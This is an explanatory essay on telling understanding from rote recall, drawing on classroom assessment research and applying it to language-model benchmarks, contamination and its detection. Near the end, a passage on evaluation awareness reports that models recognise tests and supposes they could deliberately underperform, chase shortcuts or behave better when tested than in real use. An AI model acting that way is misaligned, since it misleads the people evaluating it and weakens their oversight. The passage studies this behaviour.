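# Testing AI systems for understanding with the methods of educational assessment

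## How do examiners tell understanding from memorised answers?

Educational assessment is the practice of finding out what people have learned, usually by asking them questions and marking the answers. Candidates can answer correctly because they understand the subject or because they have memorised the answer, and examiners have long looked for ways to tell the difference. The same problem arises with language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. They answer many exam questions correctly, and people disagree about how much credit those answers deserve.

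*Rote recall* is giving a memorised answer without being able to use or adapt it. Examiners credit a candidate with *understanding* when the candidate can use, explain and adapt an idea beyond the cases taught. This definition leaves open whether there is more to understanding than that.

The American physicist Richard Feynman gave a well-known description of the problem, based on a class he taught during a sabbatical year in Brazil from August 1951 to June 1952. *Feynman, o Ensino de Física no Brasil e a Cerveja Brasileira* (Bassalo, 2019) identifies it as an electromagnetism class at the Centro Brasileiro de Pesquisas Físicas, a physics research centre in Rio de Janeiro. The students were future teachers who had already taken many physics courses. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997), Feynman says he handed out strips of polaroid, a material that passes only light whose electric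 field points in a certain direction. Light whose field stays in one direction is called polarised. The class could rotate one strip against another to tell when both were passing the same polarisation. Feynman then asked how to find the direction of polarisation with a single strip.

Nobody knew, and nobody spoke when Feynman told them to look at the light reflected from the bay outside the window. He then asked whether they had heard of Brewster's angle, and they immediately defined it as the angle at which light reflected from a medium with a refractive index (a number for how strongly the medium bends light) is completely polarised. They also knew which way the reflected light was polarised and that the tangent of the angle equals the index. But they didn't find out that the light from the bay was polarised until Feynman told them to look at the water through the polaroid and turn it.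 He concluded that they had never connected the phrase "a medium with an index" with a real material such as water. He described asking for the definition as "going into the computer with the right keywords", which retrieved an answer that telling them to look at the water did not.

A second episode in the same chapter is more troubling for an examiner. Feynman sat in on an oral entrance examination at an engineering school, where one candidate answered everything well. The examiners asked what happens to light that passes at an angle through a sheet of material with a given thickness and refractive index. The candidate said that it comes out parallel to itself but displaced. When they asked by how much, he did not know, but he worked it out. Afterwards Feynman asked him to imagine looking at something on the table through a book made of glass, and asked what would happen to the image if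 he tilted the book. The candidate said the image would be deflected by twice the angle of the tilt, which is the rule for a mirror. He had just done the calculation that answered the question, but he did not recognise glass as a material with a refractive index.

These anecdotes come from a memoir and were told decades later, so they are poor evidence of how common the condition was in Brazil, but they are useful as clear cases of it. The engineering candidate did more than recite, since he derived a quantity he did not know. An examiner who took a successful calculation as proof of understanding would have wrongly concluded that he understood.

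### Rules without reasons

The mathematics educator Richard Skemp gave teachers terms for such cases. In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Skemp (1976) argued that teachers and pupils were using the word "understanding" for two different things, a point he credited to Stieg Mellin-Olsen. *Relational understanding* is knowing both what to do and why. *Instrumental understanding* is having a rule and being able to use it, or "rules without reasons". Skemp had not previously counted the second as understanding, but he came to see that many pupils and their teachers meant exactly this by the word, so a pupil with a page of right answers would be puzzled to hear that he did not understand.

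Skemp's example is a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and giving the answer as many decimal places as the two original numbers had between them. For 4.8 × 0.6, the method correctly gives 48 × 6 = 288, then two decimal places, so 2.88. When the boy used it for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, he got 48 ÷ 6 = 8, then two decimal places, so 0.08 instead of 8. The rule works for multiplication because tenths times tenths make hundredths, but when one divides tenths by tenths, the tenths cancel. A pupil who knew this would have seen that the rule could not work for division. Skemp did not think the boy stupid, because the boy had extended what he knew in a sensible direction and had nothing to warn him that it would fail.

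Instrumental understanding is more than rote recall, because the boy could multiply decimals he had never seen, but it fails when the kind of problem changes. Skemp also acknowledged that the rules are often easier to learn and quicker to use, and that mathematicians who know the reasons behind them still frequently work by rule.

A candidate with relational understanding and one without it may write down identical lines, which makes it hard for an examiner to tell them apart. Skemp compared the difference to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor can memorise a few fixed routes, or build a mental map from which to work out any route. Someone watching the visitor walk from A to B could not easily tell which method he was using, though after a wrong turn a visitor who knew only fixed routes would be lost. Skemp thought it very hard to infer a pupil's reasoning from written work. He wrote that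 talking with the pupil was almost certainly the best way to find out, but that a teacher with a class of over 30 may not have the time.

### Bloom's taxonomy

Most teachers who want to write questions that test more than memory use a scheme drawn up by American examiners. Benjamin Bloom, then associate director of the Board of Examinations at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to share questions to reduce the work of preparing annual examinations, so they needed to agree on what each question tested. According to Krathwohl's *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), a group of measurement specialists, including Krathwohl himself, met about twice a year from 1949. Their *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956) sorted objectives into six classes, from simple to complex: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Each class was supposed to build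 on the ones before it. In the group's own examinations, students who did well on simple questions and badly on complex ones were more common than the reverse, but Bloom and his colleagues called this evidence for the order not entirely satisfactory.

The list does not include the word "understanding". Krathwohl reports that the group considered it but dropped it because teachers who wanted pupils to "really" understand could mean anything from comprehension to synthesis. The 2001 revision replaced comprehension with "understand" and turned the six classes into verbs: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. "Understand" now includes putting an idea into another form, finding a new example of it, and explaining how it works. The revisers also relaxed the strict hierarchy, since explaining something can be harder than applying a routine procedure.

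In *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning* (2002), Richard Mayer, a psychologist who worked on the revision, illustrated the main division with invented pupils. Becky and Carla read the same chapter on electrical circuits, and both can list the components of a circuit. Becky has memorised the chapter but cannot diagnose a fault, while Carla can suggest several solutions. They would get about the same mark on a test of retention, where pupils give back the material much as they received it. To tell them apart, a teacher needs a test of transfer, where pupils use something learned in one setting to solve a problem in another. With Ohm's law, for example, pupils might write out the formula in a retention test and use the law to explain a complex circuit in a transfer test.

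The standard criticism of the scheme is that a question's level depends on what the student has seen before. Bloom and his colleagues made this point themselves, with the example of two students who solve the same algebra problem. One remembers the solution because the class has already done that exact problem, and the other reasons from general principles. An observer can tell the difference only by knowing each student's earlier work. The group therefore advised that anyone classifying a question must know, or assume, what teaching came before it. In one of their sample questions, pupils choose the statements that explain why sunburn is most likely around midday. Bloom and his colleagues classed it as application, on the stated assumption that the problem was new to the pupil. If a class had gone through the question the week before, it would belong under knowledge.

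Teachers often judge whether a question tests understanding by its wording. In interviews for *Theoretical assessment design at a South African school of nursing*, one nurse educator called the taxonomy "the Bible", and another described using it to choose the verbs in exam papers. But a pupil can answer an "explain why" question from memory as easily as a "list" question.

In *Examining Bloom’s Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions*, Stringer, Santen and colleagues (2021) compared teachers' labels for questions with students' experience of them. They gave 137 first-year medical students 20 practice questions on the endocrine system. Six clinicians and educators had agreed beforehand that ten were lower-order (remembering or understanding) and ten higher-order (applying and above). After answering each question, the students said which kind they thought it was. On average they agreed with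 the staff 70.2% of the time, where guessing would have given about half. On one question that the staff had labelled higher-order, only 1.5% of students answered wrongly, and 81% called it lower-order. Students who answered a question wrongly had roughly three times the odds of calling it higher-order.

Stringer and colleagues suspect that the successful students recognised a familiar pattern and did not need to reason. That is plausible, but the study did not observe it. The students reported how a question seemed to them just after they had answered it, and an easy question may simply feel like a memory question. The results do undermine the habit of using the number of higher-order questions on a paper to measure how much thinking it demanded.

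### What a score is evidence for

An examiner cannot directly observe understanding of decimals or of reflected light. Psychologists call a quality like this, which a test is meant to measure, a *construct*. The examiner infers it from a sample of behaviour, such as the answers to perhaps twenty of the thousands of questions that would have been fair to set. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), one of the standard treatments, insists that the score is only one of many possible indicators of the construct and should never be equated with it.

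*Validity* is how good that inference is. The main American reference is the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association published jointly with two other professional bodies. The *Standards*, as quoted in the California State Personnel Board's selection manual, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of test scores. So validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from the score. A spelling test can support a sound conclusion about spelling but a very poor one about intelligence. For the same reason, a conclusion that holds for one group of candidates may fail for another, and Messick treats this as something to investigate each time.

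Messick names two main threats to validity. One is *construct underrepresentation*, where the test leaves out part of what it should cover. In the engineering examination, for example, the examiners put their question in the language of the textbook, with a sheet of material and an index, and never checked whether the candidate could recognise the situation in ordinary objects. The other is *construct-irrelevant variance*, where scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the construct. A physics paper written in difficult prose lowers the scores of poor readers who know their physics. Scores can also be too high, and Messick's examples are a reading test built on a passage that some candidates already know and a sight-reading exercise set on a piece that some musicians have practised. Memorised answers inflate scores on a test of understanding in the same way.

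It is not always obvious what should count as irrelevant. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the construct if the test is meant to measure a broader mathematical competence. An examiner has to decide what the construct includes before judging whether a test has missed some of it.

### How much one question can show

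A little arithmetic makes the point about memorised answers precise. Suppose, as a simplification, that every candidate either understands a topic or has learned it by rote. A pass on one question then changes the odds of understanding according to a simple rule:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of those who understand ÷ pass rate of rote learners)

If 90% of pupils who understand a topic and 30% of rote learners answer a question correctly, a pass triples the odds that a pupil understands (90 ÷ 30 = 3). In a year group of 200, half of whom understand, 90 pupils who understand and 30 rote learners would pass. Since 90 of the 120 passes come from pupils who understand, a pass should raise an examiner's estimate of the chance that a pupil understands from 50% to 75%. If 90% of rote learners also pass, each half of the year group produces 90 passes, and the estimate should stay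 at 50%. A pass is then no evidence of understanding, even if the question is difficult and the answer impressive.

| Pass rate, those who understand | Pass rate, rote learners | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 1/7 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |

Many people who understand the subject get the question in the last row wrong. Passing it is still four times as strong evidence of understanding as passing the question in the first row, because hardly any rote learners pass it. Difficulty alone does not produce this effect. Almost everyone may get a question about an obscure date wrong, and those who get it right will be the ones with the best memories.

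Adding questions helps only if they give a rote learner separate chances to fail. Passing two questions like the one in the first row would multiply the odds of understanding by nine if a rote learner's success on one were independent of success on the other. But if both questions come from the same worksheet, a rote learner who has memorised one answer has probably memorised the other, so the second pass adds little evidence.

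The rote learner's pass rate is the most important figure and the hardest to get, because an examiner cannot work it out from the marks alone. When 98.5% of the medical students answered that one question correctly, nearly all of them may have understood the point, or the question may have been one a rote learner could pass. The marks would be the same in both cases. The examiner has to estimate the pass rate in another way, such as by testing pupils whom a teacher has deliberately drilled without explanation, or by drawing on a teacher's long experience of what drilled pupils can and cannot do.

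### The examiner's methods and a new kind of candidate

Examiners have several ways to make rote learning less likely to succeed, or to gather evidence that a right answer alone does not provide. Each relies on an assumption about the candidate. Examiners who set unfamiliar problems assume that the candidate has not seen them, or close copies of them, before. Those who study wrong answers assume that a candidate who lacks the right idea holds a wrong one consistently enough to make predictable mistakes. Concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options come from research on such mistakes, rely on this assumption. Examiners who ask for an explanation assume that people who can explain a concept correctly can usually use it too. Those who read the candidate's working assume that the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. In an oral examination, or viva, examiners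 can choose each question based on the last answer, as Alan Turing noted in 1950 when he discussed questioning machines. They assume that the candidate cannot have prepared for every turn the questions might take.

These assumptions are mostly reasonable for pupils, and a teacher who knows the class can check some of them. Language models are developed differently. Developers start with a program with billions of adjustable numbers and train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, to predict each next fragment from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that the correct continuation becomes slightly more probable. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks with checkable answers and on feedback about which replies are better. Researchers score and compare the resulting models using *benchmarks*,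 which are fixed sets of questions with a marking rule.

A benchmark is an examination, so the same reasoning about validity applies to it. But Bloom's advice to find out what the candidate has already met is very hard to follow when the candidate is a model that has processed more text than any person could read in a lifetime. That text may include the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. If it does, the pass rate we should assume for a rote learner could be anywhere from 30% to 90% or more, and we can't tell which from the model's score.

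## What is a test worth when the candidate may have seen the questions?

Pupils also sometimes see exam questions, or close copies of them, before the exam. Some pay for coaching, many have teachers who build lessons around the test, and a few get a leaked paper. All of these can raise a rote learner's chance of passing, but by very different amounts, and a leaked paper can raise it to nearly 100%.

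Coaching usually does much less. One of the most closely studied cases is the SAT, an American college admissions test with a mathematical and a verbal section, each scored from 200 to 800. Coaching companies had advertised combined gains of over 100 points. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* compares coached and uncoached students in a national survey from the early 1990s. Students in general scored about 60 points higher on the SAT than on a preliminary version of it, so most of the average gain a company advertised would have happened without coaching. Coached students were also richer and more motivated. After adjustment for such differences, a commercial course added about 21 points, 15 in mathematics and 6 in verbal. Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, analysed a survey of more than 4,000 test-takers and also found effects far below the companies' claims.

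When a whole school district teaches to a test, the distortion can be larger. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor American district that published its schools' scores. Maths scores had dropped by about half a school year when the district switched to a new commercial test, then climbed over the next few years. The researchers gave samples of pupils other tests of the same subjects. One was a *parallel form* of the district's test, with different questions of the same kind and difficulty, and pupils did about as well on it as on the original. Another covered the same content but used some unfamiliar question formats, and pupils' maths scores on it were lower by seven months of schooling, or 15 percentile points. The new formats were harder, but the researchers had allowed for this by trying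 both tests on pupils in two other districts.

If the pupils had memorised particular questions, they should have done worse on the parallel form. They had apparently learned to handle the kind of question the district used, and this skill carried over to new questions of that kind but not to mathematics more widely. (Practice from the first sitting may have hidden a small loss on the parallel form.)

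Examination boards guard against memorised questions by keeping questions in secure banks, setting parallel forms so that candidates who sit on different days get different papers, and limiting how often they reuse a question. A computerised test that draws on a bank can also cap the share of candidates who see any one question. These defences don't help against the narrow practice that Koretz and colleagues found, because a candidate can practise a kind of question without seeing the question itself.

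Some tests have to stay the same for years so that researchers can compare scores. The Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, has had the same questions since 1995, so its security depends on keeping them from students. Teachers get the test from PhysPort's page *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, which allows only high-school and college faculty to download it and requires a login for the answer key. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) advises teachers not to send copies home with students or post the answers, because studying the questions would inflate scores.

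Research publications may threaten a test's security more than students do. Wilcox and Pollock (2019), in *Student behavior and test security in online conceptual assessment*, put two similar tests for advanced physics students online and recorded what 207 students did in their browsers. Three students printed pages and 18 copied text, and those who copied did not get higher scores. When Wilcox and Pollock later searched the web for the questions, they found no copies posted by students, but they did find research publications about the tests, some with the marking scheme near the end. They concluded that these publications might be the greatest threat to the tests' security. A program that collects web pages in bulk to train a language model picks up a marking scheme at the back of a thesis automatically, whereas a student would need persistence to find it.

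### How test questions get into training data

The simplest way for test questions to reach a model is as a verbatim copy in its training data. Researchers usually publish a benchmark's questions and answers so that others can use them, and people then repeat them in papers, forums and code collections. Developers who gather text from the public web collect these copies too. Other people reword or translate the questions, which keeps the content intact but makes the copy harder to find. Benchmarks in languages other than English also leak. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists FLORES, a translation benchmark, as contaminated in all seven open models for which it gives a result.

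A model can also see a test's solutions in training without seeing the test itself. In SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, models try to fix real bugs reported in public software projects. The projects' own fixes were already on the web, and AI developers commonly train models on such code.

Finally, developers may train a model on material that resembles a test but includes none of its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this *benchmaxxing*, and uses *benchleaking* for cases where the test's own examples entered the training data. Teachers similarly treat recalling answers from a leaked paper as cheating, but working through past papers as ordinary revision, from which a pupil may have learned something real. A model that has practised on thousands of invented word problems and then solves a new one has also done more than recall an answer. This is a problem only when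 someone draws too broad a conclusion from the score, as the public might have done in the school district.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which compares the culture of AI benchmarks to exam-driven schooling, goes further and counts exposure to any general information that points towards the right answer as part of the problem. That seems too broad to help an examiner, since a good textbook also points towards the answers.

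### How to detect contamination

Someone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. In *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on small language models, the developers index every five-word sequence in the benchmark questions, then retrieve training documents that share many of these sequences, giving more weight to rare ones. They compare both the question and the answer, flag matches above a set threshold, and check borderline cases by hand. A reworded question may share few sequences with the original, so they also search part of the data by meaning, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for texts with similar numbers. This catches some paraphrases, but someone still has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Lack of access is a bigger limitation, because outsiders can rarely search the training data of a commercial model.

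Outsiders can test a model's memory instead. They give it the first half of a test question and see whether it writes the second half word for word. A long exact match suggests that the model has seen the question, but the first half sometimes makes the rest easy to guess. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter version. The testers give the model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and check whether it produces other questions from the same test, with their answers. None of that text was in the input, so an exact match is unlikely to be chance. But this method misses any question that the model has learned from but cannot recite, so it gives only a minimum figure for contamination.

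A third method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each next fragment of text, which tend to be higher for passages in its training data. Testers can compare the original wording of a question with a paraphrase, or the published order of the questions with a shuffled order. A higher probability for the published order is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the list, because the subject does not determine the order of the questions. The method misses copies that were scattered or reordered, and high probability alone proves little, since models also assign it to ordinary, predictable prose. Many companies do not release the probabilities.

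The last approach needs only test scores. Testers reword every question and compare scores on the two versions, expecting a model that memorised the original wording to do worse on the new one. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured how well this works using results from models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models did 18.7 percentage points better on the original wording than on the paraphrase, after subtracting the gap for a clean model. Two models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. The subtraction matters because rewording can make questions harder for all models. On one benchmark, clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases.

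The method failed completely when the leaked questions were paraphrases. Models trained on the reworded test did slightly better on the reworded version than on the original, so they appeared not to have seen the questions. Xiao and Cheng detected them only by comparing their scores with scores on newly written questions.

### GSM1k, a newly written twin test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new test written to match an older one, GSM8K. GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 school maths word problems that the AI company OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it.

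Zhang and colleagues showed each writer three GSM8K problems whose solutions took the same number of steps, a rough measure of difficulty, and asked for a new problem with that number of steps. The writers used no language models. Reviewers checked each problem, and other people then solved it without seeing the answer. If their answer differed from the writer's, the researchers discarded the problem. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed. The researchers then removed another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because big numbers are harder for models, which left 1,205 problems.

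The researchers also tested whether the GSM1k problems matched those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may have been slightly easier. Two older models that the researchers considered free of contamination also did about equally well on both.

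The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size, while the most advanced models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored almost as well on both. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve many new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right, which a model that had only memorised answers could not have done.

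A model that does equally well on both tests may still have seen the old one. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the advanced models' results. The developers may have carefully removed test questions from the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that memorised answers made no difference. They leaned towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models.

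A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K does not prove that the GSM8K questions leaked. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and include a few GSM8K problems, hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar material, or had chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. In the school district, pupils who had practised a kind of question did about as well on a parallel form as on the original. GSM1k is in effect a parallel form of GSM8K, so general practice with word problems should not cause a drop. A drop points to something narrower, such as training on close variants of the GSM8K questions or releasing the version that happened to do best on them.

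### Leaks in current models

More recent evidence shows that test material has leaked into both commercial and open models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by software engineers, and companies widely used it to report programming ability. A model gets a bug report and the code, and its fix has to pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI, which published the set, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had used one model to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. The questioning model had the official fixes and could have given them away, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for this.

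Faults in the benchmark provided another sign of leakage. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as hidden tests that required a function name the task description never mentioned. A competent programmer would normally fail such a task. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the description left out, and roughly when the software's developers had added it. When a candidate correctly answers a question that nobody could answer from the information given, an examiner has good reason to suspect they have seen the marking scheme or something close to it.

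OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of bad questions rather than leakage. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examines four open *base models*, models that have not yet been trained further on tasks and feedback. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a programming question and then wrote out the next four questions in the test, including a spelling mistake from the original. The paper recalculates each model's scores, counting every recited question as wrong. The table gives three of ERNIE's results. The last column, a further calculation from the same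 figures, gives the share of the remaining questions that ERNIE answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions recited | Original score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Correct among the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

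The recalculated scores are not estimates of ability. ERNIE might have solved many of the recited problems without having seen them, and it did well on the questions it did not recite. But it may have seen those too, so the last column does not show that it can solve problems it hasn't seen. Someone would have to write a twin test to find out what the model can do.

Leakage on this scale can still make comparisons between models unreliable. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE had the highest average of the four models before the recalculation (85.2) and the lowest after it (68.6). The DeepSeek and Tencent models each lost less than 2 points. But when Xiao and Cheng replaced the original questions with paraphrases for 47 older public models, no model moved more than three places in the ranking. The two findings are compatible, because leakage changes a ranking only if some models benefit much more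 than others. The older models seem to have benefited about equally, whereas the benefit clearly varied among the four newer ones.

There are also signs of leakage from the later stages of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on whether models state rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. On the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, stated such rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. That example is weak evidence by itself, since the model could have learned conventional ranges from a music textbook. Schaeffer and Räuker's own result is stronger evidence, because when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following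 the rule.

### Private and dated questions

Benchmark makers have adopted some of the examiners' defences. They can put a password on the files, or add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the test from their training data. The string only works if developers look for it and every copy of the test includes it. A stronger defence is to keep the questions private. Zhang and colleagues held back GSM1k and promised to release it when three unrelated open models reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first. They could not keep it completely secret, because testing a commercial model meant sending the questions to the company that ran it, so they kept extra questions in reserve in case the others leaked.

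Other benchmarks use questions dated after the developers stopped collecting a model's training data, and replace them regularly. If the dates are accurate, the training data can't contain the exact questions, but a new question may still closely resemble an old one. Frequent replacement also makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's, which is why the Force Concept Inventory has kept the same questions for so long.

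Private tests have worked reasonably well against leaks. GSM1k revealed inflated scores on the public test, and OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes. OpenAI found many broken tasks in two public benchmarks, so relying on a private one requires considerable trust that its questions are sound.

### Candidates that recognise an exam

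Even a fresh question may not show how a candidate normally behaves. Pupils know when they are sitting an exam, and examiners usually count on this to get their best effort. Koretz and colleagues worried that pupils would not try hard on a test with no consequences. Language models can often recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's range did best. Models do not always mention what they have recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when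 asked afterwards, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, look for shortcuts to a high mark, or behave better than it does in ordinary use. It is unclear how often this happens. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. For an examiner testing for understanding, the main worry is a low score, which may reflect a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability. A high score on fresh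 questions is less open to this doubt, because recognising an exam does not enable a model to solve a problem that is beyond it.

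## Do transfer problems reveal understanding in models?

A fresh question stops a candidate from repeating a memorised answer, but the candidate may still be repeating a memorised method. In a study by Koretz and colleagues, pupils could do new maths questions of the kind they had practised but did worse on unfamiliar formats. Examiners therefore also alter the problem so that the method no longer fits as taught, and the candidate has to know why it worked to adapt it. Psychologists call transfer *near* when the new setting closely resembles the old one and *far* when it does not.

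The best-known classroom example, finding the area of a parallelogram, comes from the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer's *Productive Thinking* (1945). A teacher can show pupils how to drop a perpendicular from an upper corner to the base, measure it, and multiply it by the length of the base. The rule works because the perpendicular cuts off a triangle that, moved to the other end, completes a rectangle. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) compares pupils who learned only the procedure with pupils who learned to see the rearrangement. Both groups did well on ordinary parallelograms.

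The teacher then changes the figure. If the parallelogram stands on a short side and leans far over, the perpendicular from an upper corner falls outside the base, and the pupil's drawing no longer looks like the one in the lesson. TECFA's *Gestalt Theory (Wertheimer)*, a summary from an educational technology unit in Geneva, contrasts regular figures, where the standard procedure works, with figures of a novel shape or orientation. Pupils who had learned by rote responded, "We haven't had that yet." Those who had understood the rearrangement could find the areas of unfamiliar figures and tell which figures it would not solve.

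Charles Judd published an experiment with the same structure in 1908. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water, and one group also heard an explanation of how water bends light and shifts the target's apparent position. The explanation made no difference to their scores at that depth. But when the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches, the children who had heard it did much better than the others. As the National Research Council points out, testing only the practised task would have missed the difference between the groups.

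### People often fail to transfer what they know

Transfer is a less reliable test of understanding than these examples suggest. Later experiments showed that a candidate can remember the right idea and still not use it.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads leading to it, so the general sends small groups down all the roads at once.

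In one experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a recall test. They then tried the tumour problem. The experimenters told some of them that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how.

| What the students had | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story (from a separate experiment) | 8% (4 of 50) |
| The memorised story, no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
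| The memorised story and a hint | 92% (11 of 12) |

The groups with and without the hint remembered the story equally well. Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of the 15 students without a hint had noticed the connection and used it successfully. The groups were small, but later work found a similar pattern. Pedone (2001) reports that across these studies, about 10% of students typically solve the problem without the story. With the story, about 30% solve it without a hint, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint.

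An examiner can apply the odds rule to the figures in the table. Suppose half the candidates know the fortress story and the examiner sets the tumour problem without a hint. A fail multiplies the odds that a candidate knows the story by 80 ÷ 92, or 0.87, so the examiner's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%. With the hint, a fail multiplies the odds by 8 ÷ 92, or about 0.09, and the estimate should fall to about 8%. A fail is strong evidence only with the hint, because candidates who know the story then don't have to notice its connection to the problem themselves.

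But people can know a story without understanding its principle. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes later experiments in which Gick and Holyoak asked people to write down what two such stories had in common. Of those who stated the shared principle well, 91% then solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 30% of those who stated it poorly. The more able participants may simply have done better at both tasks. Still, the result suggests that failing without a hint is weak evidence that someone lacks the relevant knowledge, and rather better evidence that they lack a general grasp of the principle.

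Teachers meet many cases between rote knowledge and understanding. *Inflexible Knowledge*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, a teachers' union, describes a student who has learned about classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal that regularly precedes something else, such as a bell before food. The student recognises one new example of it but misses another. The article concludes that this knowledge is more than rote but still tied to the dogs, food and bells of the original lesson. A test with a single transfer question could have classed the student as understanding the concept or not, depending on which example it used.

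Researchers have disputed for a century whether far transfer occurs. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that researchers had been comparing unlike cases because they had not specified how the new situation differed from the old one. They list nine dimensions on which transfer can vary. Three concern what the candidate transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance that the examiner looks for, and whether the candidate has to remember which skill to use. The other six concern the setting, which may differ in subject, place, time, purpose, social situation, and medium, such as speech or writing. A pupil who uses Friday's algebra in Monday's physics lesson transfers it to a different subject, but after only a few days. Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate one overall effect for far transfer, and an examiner should be equally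 wary of concluding that a candidate simply can or cannot transfer.

Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, blame some failures of transfer on the way psychologists test for it. In a typical experiment, the candidate works without books, colleagues or a chance to try something and revise it. They call this *sequestered problem solving*, after the practice of isolating a jury, and propose also testing *preparation for future learning*, or how well people learn something new when they have resources. In one of their studies, fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to save the bald eagle. Both groups' plans were poor. But when the researchers asked what each group would need to find out, the children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are, while the college students asked about ecosystems, predators and the specialists a plan would need.

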